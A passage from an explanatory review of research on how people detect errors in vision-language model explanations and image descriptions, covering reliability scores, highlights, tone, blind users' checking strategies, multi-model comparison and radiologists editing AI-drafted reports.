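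He and colleagues designed two scores for the explanations that VLMs give. Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's visual details that the image supports. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. Both range from 0 to 1 and can be computed without knowing the right answer.

To compute visual fidelity:

1. GPT-4o turns the visual details in the explanation into yes/no questions, worded so that "yes" means the detail is right. If the explanation mentions heavy traffic, one question might be whether the street is busy.
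2. A VLM, also GPT-4o by default, answers each question from the image.
3. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions.

To compute contrastiveness:

1. GPT-4o hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation.
2. It turns the question and each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon."
3. Another model estimates the probability that the masked explanation supports each statement.
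4. The score is the probability for the chosen answer divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the answers.

In the noon example, the verifier confirmed half the details, so visual fidelity was 0.50. One false detail was that the shadows showed the sun at its peak. The masked explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with 0.72, while the other two options were close to zero. Dividing 0.98 by the total of 1.72 gives a contrastiveness of about 0.57. The total can exceed 1 because the model tests each statement separately. Multiplying visual fidelity by contrastiveness gives 0.29, a much clearer warning than the high scores from the measures that ignore the image.

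The same calculation works less well for some other answers:

| Question | VLM's answer | Visual fidelity | Contrastiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the white substance on the cupcakes? | Icing (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which word describes this surface? | Empty (wrong, it is crowded) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| What is in this bottle? | Spices (wrong, bacon bits) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
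| What colour are those pants? | Pink (right) | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The answer about the pink trousers is right but has the lowest product of the four. The explanation was only that the man was wearing pink pajamas and that this was an unusual choice. After the masking step removed the word "pink", the explanation probably gave no reason to choose pink over blue or red. Many questions about colour or number may have this problem, because the answer is itself the visible evidence.

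Each score also misses a flaw that the other can partly detect. An explanation can have perfect visual fidelity when every detail is true but irrelevant. Contrastiveness doesn't take the image into account, so a specific fabrication, such as a clock showing twelve, could raise it. The product of the two scores is high only when both are high.

Neither score gives extra weight to the detail that decides the answer. If an explanation lists ten details and only the decisive one is false, its visual fidelity is 0.90. An explanation with the same false detail and only one true detail would get 0.50. A model could raise its score by adding true details that don't affect the answer.

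The checking was fairly accurate. Experts reviewed 210 of the yes/no questions and judged that 95.2% were properly based on the explanation and image, and that the verifier answered 95.0% correctly. Agreement between the final scores and expert ratings, corrected for chance, was moderate, at about 0.5 for visual fidelity and 0.4 for contrastiveness. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.68 and 0.46, so part of the difficulty is that people also find contrastiveness hard to judge.

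### What people did with the scores

For the main experiment, He and colleagues took 100 questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset whose multiple-choice questions about photographs require some common sense. An older VLM, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, had answered half of them correctly. Participants saw the question, the options, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. They earned ten cents for each right judgment and lost ten cents from their bonus for each wrong one.

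Each condition had 30 participants, who judged ten answers each, for a total of 300 judgments. One group saw no score, and another saw a random number:

| Shown with the explanation | Correct judgments, excluding "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
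| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Both scores, side by side | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

Compared with showing no score, showing the product of the scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. It reduced over-reliance by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3. In relative terms, people accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers and rejected 38% fewer right ones. Showing the scores side by side helped less, perhaps because people had to work out for themselves that one low score was enough reason to doubt the answer.

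Over-reliance also fell by 10 points when people saw a random number, about two thirds of the fall with the product. A fall in over-reliance alone is therefore weak evidence that a score tells people anything. Converting the percentages back into counts makes it possible to separate sensitivity from criterion, leaving out the "unsure" responses:

| | Wrong answers: rejected / accepted / unsure | Right answers: rejected / accepted / unsure | d' | c |
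|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 44 / 91 / 15 | 21 / 118 / 11 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Random number | 50 / 76 / 24 | 27 / 104 / 19 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Product | 69 / 68 / 13 | 13 / 122 / 15 | 1.31 | 0.65 |

The random number barely changed sensitivity. It made people more suspicious of all answers, including correct ones, and more often unsure. With the product, sensitivity more than doubled and the criterion moved only slightly, so people were using the information in the score. They still accepted almost as many wrong answers as they rejected.

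The size of the benefit is uncertain. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the 15-point fall in over-reliance would be roughly 4 to 26 points. The real interval is probably wider, because each person made ten judgments and three people judged each answer. The margins He and colleagues report for the over-reliance rates are too narrow even assuming independence. They appear to be based on all 300 judgments, although only the 150 judgments of wrong answers count toward these rates.

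Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, but LLaVA answered about 70% of the larger question set correctly. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates on that set, the product would reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong from about 25% to about 20%. But people might check less strictly when errors are rarer, as they do in visual search.

He and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about photographs they had taken. Participants accepted 55.3% of wrong answers without a score and 44.7% when they saw visual fidelity as a number. Their accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.7%. The researchers did not test contrastiveness or the product with people on these questions. They tested the scores only automatically on MMMU-Pro, a harder set covering many academic subjects. For the tests with people, they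 recruited participants online and hid the images from them, and they call for further tests with blind and low-vision people.

### Labels, descriptions and better models

In the product condition, the screen described the number as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct, without using the term "product". He et al. then showed the same numbers under other names, such as confidence that the explanation described the image accurately. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 70.2%, and over-reliance stayed near 45%. They conclude that people respond to the number more than to its label. Accuracy and over-reliance fit that conclusion, but the share of right answers that people rejected ranged from 8.7% to 16.0%. Each figure comes from 150 judgments, which is too few to rule out an effect of the label on these rejections.

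Describing visual fidelity in words worked better than giving it as a number. Instead of a percentage, some participants saw up to two details that the verifier had confirmed and up to two that it had not. They accepted 45.3% of wrong answers, compared with 58.7% with the percentage. On VizWiz, accuracy reached 69.1%. A description tells people which details were not confirmed, so they can decide whether those details matter to the answer. This partly makes up for the fact that the score weighs decisive and trivial details equally.

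Describing contrastiveness in words worked worse than showing it as a number. The description listed other answers that the explanation also supported. People who saw it accepted just as many wrong answers as those who saw the number, and they rejected 16.0% of right ones, up from 8.7%. Naming an alternative may give people a reason to doubt an answer even when it is correct.

A reliability score helps only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. He et al. report that a score's calibration error, the mismatch between the score and how often answers are right, accounted for about 60% of the differences in user accuracy. The idea is sensible, but the data are a weak test of it because they cover only four types of score. With four points, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 23% of the time.

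The benefit may also be smaller with better models, though people in the experiment judged only LLaVA's answers. On A-OKVQA, average visual fidelity was 0.18 higher for LLaVA's right answers than for its wrong ones, but the difference was only 0.09 for GPT-4o. For contrastiveness, the difference was about 0.25 for both models. A stronger model may describe the image accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, and visual fidelity can't detect that.

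For VizWiz, GPT-4o's wrong answers had a slightly higher average product than its right ones. Much of this seems to be due to faults in the answer key. An expert examined 20 answers marked wrong despite visual fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid. In one case, GPT-4o had recognised downtown Toronto where the key had something like "tall buildings".

A much simpler score, the probability LLaVA assigns to the words it produces, might do nearly as well on easy questions. On A-OKVQA, it separated right from wrong answers almost as well as the product did and was better calibrated. On MMMU-Pro, it hardly separated them at all. The experiment didn't show participants this probability, so it is unclear whether the additional calls to GPT-4o improved their decisions on the easier questions more than showing it would have.

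### Highlights for people who can see the image

A person who can see the image can check an answer against it without relying on a verifier. They need to know where to look, which a box or heatmap can show them.

The best reason to expect a benefit comes from a task with no photographs. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with an AI that sometimes drew a path through a wall. Marking the illegal step in blue reduced over-reliance, because it showed people exactly where the mistake was and anyone could see that a path can't cross a wall. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since only 15 of the 286 participants saw the blue marking and 16 saw a path that stopped at the error.

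Heatmaps of a VLM's attention usually show which areas of the image influenced the answer, and the person has to work out whether those areas justify it. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) added maps of areas likely to cause errors, and found the combination more helpful to users than attention maps alone.

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExVQA, a system that makes the highlight part of the answering process. Given a scanned page and a question, it produces a heatmap of relevant areas, draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and reads the answer only from inside that box. A highlight added afterwards may not show what a model relied on, but CoExVQA can't take the answer from anywhere else on the page.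 The restriction lowers accuracy. On one set of documents, the system gave exactly the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 80% for a similar model without the restriction, which also processed the page in finer detail.

Some of its errors should be easy to catch. In one example, the box enclosed the right figure in a table of expenses, but the system read 10,596 as 10,646. In another, it gave a bill's total as $1,000, but the box contained no readable text. A box around a plausible phrase in the wrong part of the page is more dangerous, because the answer matches the highlighted text.

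Indrehus and colleagues tested the system with 17 people, 11 of them students. Each saw six answers with their highlights and judged whether the answers were right. Each then had six more questions without the system's answer, and had to work it out from the page and the highlights. Four examples in each set came from correct predictions and two from incorrect ones:

| What the researchers measured | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
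|---|---|---|
| Judged the system's answer to be right | 88% | 9% |
| Found the right answer with the highlights | 88% | 15% |

In the first row, participants caught 91% of the wrong answers and rejected 12% of the right ones. The study had no group without highlights, so these results are not evidence that the highlights helped. The page was on the screen, and participants may have been able to check the answers just by reading it. The 91% figure also comes from only two examples, which may have been easy.

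The researchers interpret the second row as a sign that bad highlights don't create false confidence, since confidence fell to 3.35 out of 7. But bad highlights may also do harm, since participants who were shown them seldom found the right answer, even though they had the whole page. The highlights may have kept them looking in the wrong place, although some may just have been following the instruction to use only the highlights.

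Participants also rated their agreement with statements about the system on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement was 6.0 that the box helped them verify answers, 5.8 that they would double-check even when the evidence looked strong, and 5.4 that the box sometimes marked text that did not support the answer. It was only 3.7 that the heatmap matched where they would have looked themselves. Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the highlights support verification without causing blind trust. But the study didn't let participants skip checking, so it couldn't test whether they would double-check as they said.

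### When the highlight is wrong

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled comparison of the kind the document study lacks. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who were not specialist radiologists. A model suggested one finding per chest X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists rated how factually correct the explanations were, separately from whether the suggested finding was right.

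Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, even though participants could see the X-ray. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful type of explanation. The heatmap may have helped because it marks a specific location. Text can describe a shadow on the lung without saying exactly where it is, but a reader who sees nothing at the marked location has a reason to doubt the text.

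The correctness of the explanation mattered as well. Kayser and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| | The suggested finding is right | The suggested finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is mostly correct | Convincing: people rightly agree | Misleading: people wrongly agree |
| The explanation is mostly incorrect | Confusing: people doubt a right finding | Revealing: people notice the error |

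An explanation can accurately describe something in a medical image even when the diagnosis attached to it is wrong. More accurate explanations could therefore increase over-reliance if the answers don't improve too. The same can happen with ordinary photographs. If a model falsely claims that a boat is wooden, a box around the hull highlights the right part of the image and may make the claim look checked. But if the model invents a toy gun, any box drawn for it has to enclose something else, which could expose the fabrication at once.

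About half of the physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) also trusted the false AI diagnoses, across all the types of explanation. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. A box combined with a written report did best, but 32% of diagnoses were still false and 20% partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per type of explanation, so the ranking may partly reflect which cases were paired with which explanation.

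Highlights in text can also make people check answers faster and trust them more. *HoT* (2025) tested a method that highlights facts in a question and the matching facts in a text model's reasoning. People checked answers almost 25% faster with the highlights than without them, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was right even when it was wrong. This looks like a shift in criterion, which may go unnoticed if most of the answers people see are right.

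The effect might be weaker for images. Matching highlighted words can look like proof that a text answer is supported, whereas a person shown a box around part of a photograph still has to interpret what is inside. But people may also find a precise-looking box persuasive without inspecting its contents. No published experiment seems to have compared an ordinary image description that links each claim to a region with the same description without links. Such an experiment would need some wrong links, and enough true claims to show whether people had become better at checking or only more trusting.

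### Confident and hesitant wording

People can take the wording of an explanation as a sign of reliability even when the interface shows no score. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people. Each participant saw an image, a short description of a social situation, and a VLM's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

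Participants flagged 66.3% of explanations with a fabricated detail and 15.5% of those without any error, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4. They flagged only 39.4% of explanations that left out an important step. People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7 on average, almost as high as the 3.23 for error-free explanations, while people who caught one rated it at 1.99.

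The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. Confident versions used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", and hedged versions used "might" and "perhaps". People flagged 40.5% of confident explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones. Their agreement and reported trust barely changed, so a survey of trust would not have shown the effect.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors. They describe the three tone percentages as averages over the types of planted error, but the detection rates for those types average about 58%, so the tone percentages must also include error-free explanations. Some of the difference between tones may therefore come from false alarms. A confident tone may have made people less willing to object in general, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

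Hedging would have the opposite effect. If a VLM writes "perhaps" everywhere, readers may become more suspicious without getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, much as they did with the random number. Hedging would be more informative if the model did it mainly on claims it is likely to get wrong. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers assigned the tone at random, regardless of whether the reasoning contained an error.

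Moral judgments are also an unusual test case, since people may object to the reasoning because they dislike the verdict. This is less likely with a claim about the colour of curtains, and people who can see the curtains have less need to rely on tone. Confident wording may matter more when the image is unclear or out of sight. It may also matter more in long explanations, which give people more claims to check and more reason to skim, but neither Park and colleagues nor He and colleagues varied length separately from content.

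## How blind and low-vision people check image descriptions

Participants in He and colleagues' experiments had only text and scores to judge by, because the researchers had hidden the image. A blind person who asks a phone what is in a can has the object itself, and can shake it, scan its barcode, photograph it again or ask a neighbour. These checks can expose errors that careful reading of the description would not, but each takes effort and misses some kinds of error.

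### Checks that don't need sight

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account in *Misfitting With AI*. In September and October 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States, all but one of them blind, who used visual assistance apps every day or every week. Before the interviews, they asked participants for examples of output they trusted, doubted or felt unsure about. All 26 used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that then relied on older computer vision, and only seven used Be My AI, which runs on a VLM. Many of the errors participants described therefore came from older tools that read text or name objects.

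People can describe only the errors they eventually noticed, so interviews can show how a check works but not how often it fails. The checks differ in what they can reveal:

| Check | What it can expose | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and prior knowledge | Claims that don't fit the situation | Plausible errors | Little effort, but a surprising truth may look false |
| Touch and sound | A wrong object, shape or material | Print, and anything out of reach | The person needs the object at hand |
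| Another photo | Errors caused by blur or bad framing | Errors the model repeats | Time, and the difficulty of aiming a camera |
| A second tool | Errors that only one tool makes | Errors both tools make | Time, and conflicts that neither tool can settle |
| A sighted person | Most visible errors | Details the helper also overlooks | Waiting, and some loss of privacy |

Blind and low-vision people can often catch errors from context. One participant rejected Be My AI's description of a familiar bar because it named brands that the bar didn't sell. Others mentally corrected "dot corn" to "dot com" in web addresses. But context is less useful when the error is plausible. Seeing AI presented the date "10/01" in a work document as a deadline of October 1, when the actual date was January 10.

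Context can also make people doubt accurate descriptions. Be My AI told a teacher that there was a vending machine in the staff room. The teacher had never come across one in a staff room and was sceptical until a colleague confirmed it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, cites earlier research in which people decided whether to verify a response partly by how believable it seemed. A plausible fabrication can therefore go undetected, because it fits the context and gives the person no reason to try another check.

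Touch is good evidence where it applies because it doesn't depend on the camera or the model. An app described one participant's supermarket packet as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another participant doubted that a shirt was light blue because its fabric felt like that of a lavender one. This check worked only because the participant already knew which shirt had that fabric.

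Some people test a claim by acting on it. One person asked Be My AI for the extension number of their office phone, dialled the number it gave, and reached the school counsellor instead. This method works well for a phone number, where an error does little harm, but it would be dangerous for a medicine dose.

A second photo helps if the first was blurred or badly framed. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) took several photos of the same thing and looked for agreement. However, people can't easily tell whether the photo or the model caused an error. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which blind users often blamed their own photo for a wrong answer when little was at stake. Someone who does this will keep retaking photos without becoming more suspicious of the model.

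Questioning the same model again is an even weaker check. When Be My AI called one participant's white cane a hiking pole, the participant asked whether it was a cane, and the app kept calling it a hiking pole. When the person who had dialled the wrong extension told the app about the mistake, it apologised. Neither reply is strong evidence of what the image shows, since a model can persist in an error or give way to a user who is wrong.

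A second app provides more independent evidence, but the user may still not know which description is right. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues photographed a room, and one app reported a clock while another reported a hat. The participant couldn't tell which was right, or whether either was. A barcode is often a better second source because reading it involves no interpretation of the scene. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* scanned cans first and then checked whether the AI's description matched. Scanning identifies the product but not, for instance, its expiry date. It also fails for products missing from the app's database, such as the imported ones another person bought at a Mexican grocery.

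Only a sighted person can compare the description directly with the image. Participants in both studies asked sighted people for help when accuracy mattered, as with money or documents. But people often want to keep these private, and one reason to use an app is to avoid needing help. *More Than Just Access* (2026), another interview study, observes that AI descriptions are least trustworthy when people have no other way to check them, which is often why they asked for a description.

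### From short captions to fluent answers

Blind people trusted automatic captions before VLMs existed. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) studied computer-generated captions of images on social media and found that people assumed the captions were correct, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025). A caption that fits the post around it gives a reader little reason to doubt it. MacLeod and colleagues argued for designs that encourage mistrust, such as stating how likely the caption is to be wrong.

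ImageExplorer, a system that Lee, Herskovitz and colleagues presented in 2022, lets people explore an image by touch, in layers of increasing detail. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did, though more scepticism doesn't necessarily mean better detection. Exploring an image in parts gives people more chances to notice something odd, such as an accordion in a kitchen, but an invented kettle would not stand out.

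Participants trusted image descriptions more in a diary study of a VLM app than in an earlier diary study of captioning systems by an overlapping team. In the earlier study, only 32% of 316 descriptions got the highest rating for accuracy, and trust averaged 2.43 out of 4. For the later study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an app on GPT-4o, a 2024 VLM. Twenty blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks between October and December 2024 and made 551 entries. About 92% of the initial one-sentence descriptions contained no hallucination, and trust averaged 3.76 out of 5, equivalent to 3.07 on the earlier study's scale.

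The app did much worse when people asked follow-up questions. The researchers judged 549 of these to be answerable from the photo. The app gave false information in response to 122 (22%) and no relevant answer to 81. Of the replies that did answer the question, 26% contained something false. For questions about text or graphics, the figure was 46% (54 of 118). These errors were often subtle, such as a dose of 100 mg given as 200 mg, and context and touch are least likely to expose errors of this kind. Newer models may well do better.

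Participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of 446 completed entries. Low ratings typically followed an error that the participant had discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. In one case, the app reported no visible blue mould on a piece of cheese, but a nearby friend saw some. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking after repeated accurate answers, much as people do when other automated aids become more reliable.

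Together, the published 22% error rate and high average trust ratings don't establish that people believed the false answers. People rated whole entries, including many in which they asked no question and the description was right. The scale also had three positive options and only one clearly negative one. Comparing trust in entries with and without false answers would be more informative.

In *Say It My Way* (2026), eleven blind people recorded 363 interactions with Be My AI in their daily lives. One rejected an expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because the salad couldn't be that old. A few accepted wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, which were hard to verify. Most interactions took place in familiar surroundings (88%) and involved familiar items (73%). Prior knowledge is most useful in these cases, so people may catch fewer errors in unfamiliar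 places, such as a hotel room.

Both diary studies used still photographs. An assistant that describes a live camera view presumably leaves less time for checking, and there is little field evidence on what people do then. A blind person who helped Liu and colleagues design their system had tried one such assistant, Gemini Live, on a familiar campus and "got totally disoriented".

Liu and colleagues built a map that people explore with a finger on a laptop trackpad while a conversational agent answers questions. If the agent says that a theatre is to the northeast, the user can move a finger that way and feel whether it is there. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried the system, and some of them checked spoken directions this way. Because the agent and the trackpad use the same map data, users can catch the agent misreading the map but can't detect that the map is out of date, for example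 if the theatre has closed.

### Comparing several descriptions of one image

Chen and colleagues automated the habit of asking a second app. Their prototype works in four steps:

1. The system sends the image and the user's question three times to each of three VLMs: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This produces nine descriptions.
2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the descriptions into single facts and groups those about the same thing.
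3. It writes a combined description that joins conflicting facts with "or" and shows how many of the nine descriptions support each.
4. It condenses this into a summary of agreements, disagreements and details that only some models mention.

Answers vary even when a model is given the same image and question twice, because it generates words partly at random. They also vary with small changes in the question. When asked "Do they match?" about some clothes, Gemini answered that they didn't really match, but when asked whether they went well together, it called them a fairly standard combination. The prototype can paraphrase questions to reveal these differences, but the researchers kept the wording fixed in their experiment.

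Users can choose how to see the level of support. In one example, the combined description lists a coffee table's top as marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%). The version with sources shows that all three "glass" answers came from Claude, while GPT-4o answered marble every time and Gemini's answers varied between marble and wood. The percentages don't show that one model consistently disagreed with another. Of the 15 participants, five preferred sources, four preferred percentages, two preferred words such as "poorly supported", and four wanted no indication of support.

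All 15 participants were blind, though six could perceive some light, and all had used VLM-based tools. Each judged descriptions of nine images that the researchers chose for their difficulty. Three were hard for models to interpret, such as a map full of numbers. Three were poor photographs, and three came with questions of taste, such as whether an outfit matched.

For three of the images, a participant got a single description. For another three, they got a list of all nine, and for the rest, the combined description with its summary. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, which could mean incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. They then rated how reliable the descriptions seemed. With 15 people and three images each, every column below covers 45 viewings:

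| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average per viewing | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

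Fourteen participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary format first. Most found the list tiring because a screen reader reads text aloud in order, so they had to remember earlier descriptions to notice a conflict.

### Better detection or more suspicion

Chen and colleagues report that their approach increased people's ability to identify unreliable claims by a factor of 4.9. That is the ratio of the totals, 118 to 24, which include mistaken flags and irrelevant comments. Flags on claims that were in fact incorrect or speculative still rose about fivefold with the combined format, from 18 to 91, while mistaken flags rose from 5 to 13. The share of these flags that were justified therefore rose from 78% to 88%. If participants had only become more suspicious, that share would probably have stayed level or fallen.

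The comparison has a serious weakness because nine descriptions make more claims than one, and so contain more errors to find. If each single description had three unreliable claims and each combined description had fifteen, participants would have flagged about 13% of them in both conditions, and the extra errors would explain the whole gain. The real difference in the number of errors was probably smaller. But the study doesn't report how many true and false claims each format contained, so nobody can calculate a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or sensitivity.

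Conflicting descriptions also help people notice that something is wrong, but don't show them which description to believe. When the main piece of furniture in a room is a bed in Claude's description and an armchair or couch in Gemini's, at least one description is wrong. A participant can tell that the furniture is in doubt without knowing what is in the room. Noticing the conflict is useful if it prompts them to ask someone, but it's a more modest skill than telling true claims from false ones.

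A fairer test would count how many of the false claims in one description people reject with and without the other eight descriptions. It would also count how many true claims they reject, because participants sometimes treated an omission as a disagreement. One flagged a correct figure for Romania on the map because the country appeared in descriptions from only some of the models.

The fall in perceived reliability is just as ambiguous. All nine images were difficult, so less trust was probably appropriate. But the researchers included no easy images that every model described correctly, so the ratings can't show whether people still trust good descriptions, as they would if their trust were calibrated.

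Even so, varied descriptions of an image seem to help people notice errors they would otherwise accept because the wording sounds confident. One participant considered a single description of a graph very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although the graph was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When participants had only one description, they most often objected to a lack of detail (13 of 24 flags), which isn't evidence that the details given are false.

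### When every description contains the same error

Comparing descriptions works only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If nine descriptions all mentioned a kettle that isn't in the image, the kettle would appear in the list of agreements and look better supported than it did in a single description.

The effect can be large. Take an invented description with 100 claims, 10 of them fabricated. Eight other descriptions also mention 60 of the 90 true claims, while the remaining 30 are missing from at least one. A cautious reader accepts only what all nine descriptions say. The result depends on how many of the 10 fabrications they share:

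| Fabrications that all nine share | Fabrications caught | True claims rejected | Sensitivity (d') | Fabricated share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 1.71 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 0.68 | 6.3% |
| 7 | 3 of 10 | 30 of 90 | −0.09 | 10.4% |

Agreement is useful evidence in the first case, but in the last, the reader rejects a third of the true claims, and the claims they keep include a slightly higher share of fabrications than the original text.

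Chen and colleagues didn't test fabrications that all the models share, so it is unclear which row is closest to real use. Models probably share a fair number of fabrications, because they learn from similar material on the web, and Saito and colleagues found that wrong sentences in captions tend to have more probable wording than correct ones. If models invent objects because those objects usually appear in similar scenes, several models may well invent the same one. Three answers from one model are even less independent than one answer from each of three models.

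All nine descriptions in the prototype also come from the same photograph. If a thumb covers part of a label, every model has to fill in the same missing word. A second photo from another angle would help. Chen and colleagues list different images as a possible source of variation, but their prototype doesn't use them.

People who see several descriptions may also stop looking for other signs of error. Participants with a single description made 24 flags, all for reasons other than disagreement between descriptions. Only 4 of 101 flags were for such reasons with the list, and only 6 of 118 with the combined format. The time limit could explain some of this difference, as could claims that were both disputed and suspicious in other ways. But the difference suggests that participants gave very little scrutiny to claims on which the models agreed. One participant said that agreement made her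 feel "pretty secure".

Researchers could measure this risk by including images for which every model's description contains the same false claim, then comparing how often people accept the claim after reading one description and after reading nine. If agreement makes people more likely to accept it, an interface could at least warn them that all the descriptions are based on the same photo. Calling the pharmacy is a much better way to check a medicine dose than relying on matching descriptions, even nine of them.

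## How radiologists correct drafts written from medical images

Radiologists are better placed than most people to check VLM output. Unlike a blind user of a description app, a radiologist editing an AI-written report can see the image, has trained for years to read such scans, and is responsible for every sentence in a report they sign. Studies suggest that AI drafts save radiologists time, but few report how many of the drafts' errors remain after editing.

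### From draft to signed report

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe the workflow at an American health system with 12 hospitals. After a patient's X-ray, a model receives the image, the reason for the examination and an earlier image for comparison, and writes a draft report in about three seconds. The radiologist opens the draft in the usual reporting software, reads the X-ray, edits the text and signs it, much as a senior radiologist corrects a trainee's report.

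Radiologists' insertions, deletions and substitutions came to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other body parts. Many of these edits may have been stylistic, so the amount of editing doesn't measure how many errors they corrected.

Sometimes two people check the same draft. In *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024), residents (doctors training in radiology) edited the model's drafts, and senior radiologists then reviewed the edited versions. The second reader may catch errors the first missed, but may look less closely because a colleague has already checked.

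### Invented and omitted findings

A radiologist can check an invented finding in the draft, such as a lung nodule that isn't there, by looking for it on the scan. If the draft omits a real nodule, nothing in the text prompts a check, so the radiologist has to find the nodule independently.

The definition of hallucination that Mickus and colleagues use does not include omissions. In a radiology report, however, a missed finding can also produce a false statement, because reports list what is normal. A draft that misses fluid around the lung may contain the sentence "No pleural effusion", which the image contradicts. That sentence looks like the routine negative statements around it.

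Unedited drafts seem to leave out real findings more often than they include false ones. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers judged chest X-ray reports written by a model or by radiologists. Readers marked false-negative findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and false-positive findings in 11.3%, compared with 17.8% and 9.7% for radiologists' reports.

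The best evidence that the two kinds of error affect radiologists differently comes from studies of image classifiers, which mark or score suspicious areas but don't write reports. These studies are only background here, but they bear on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against the available evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

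False prompts did not cause the same harm. In the 14 cases where the tool marked something harmless, the share that readers correctly left alone rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false prompts, but the prompts also carried suspicion scores, some of them low. On one normal mammogram, the three prompts had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked it fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. Radiologists may find it harder to reject a nodule that a draft includes without a score.

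*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians checked text with planted errors and had no image to compare it with. They caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. Radiologists have an advantage because the missing finding is on the scan, but this helps only if they search the scan as thoroughly as they would without a draft.

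### How many errors survive editing

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had radiologists edit drafts, some of which contained planted errors. One qualified radiologist and two residents each reported on 20 chest CT scans, half with a draft and half with a standard template. The researchers had GPT-4 create the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into a normal template and, for half the scans, adding one to three errors, such as false positives and false negatives.

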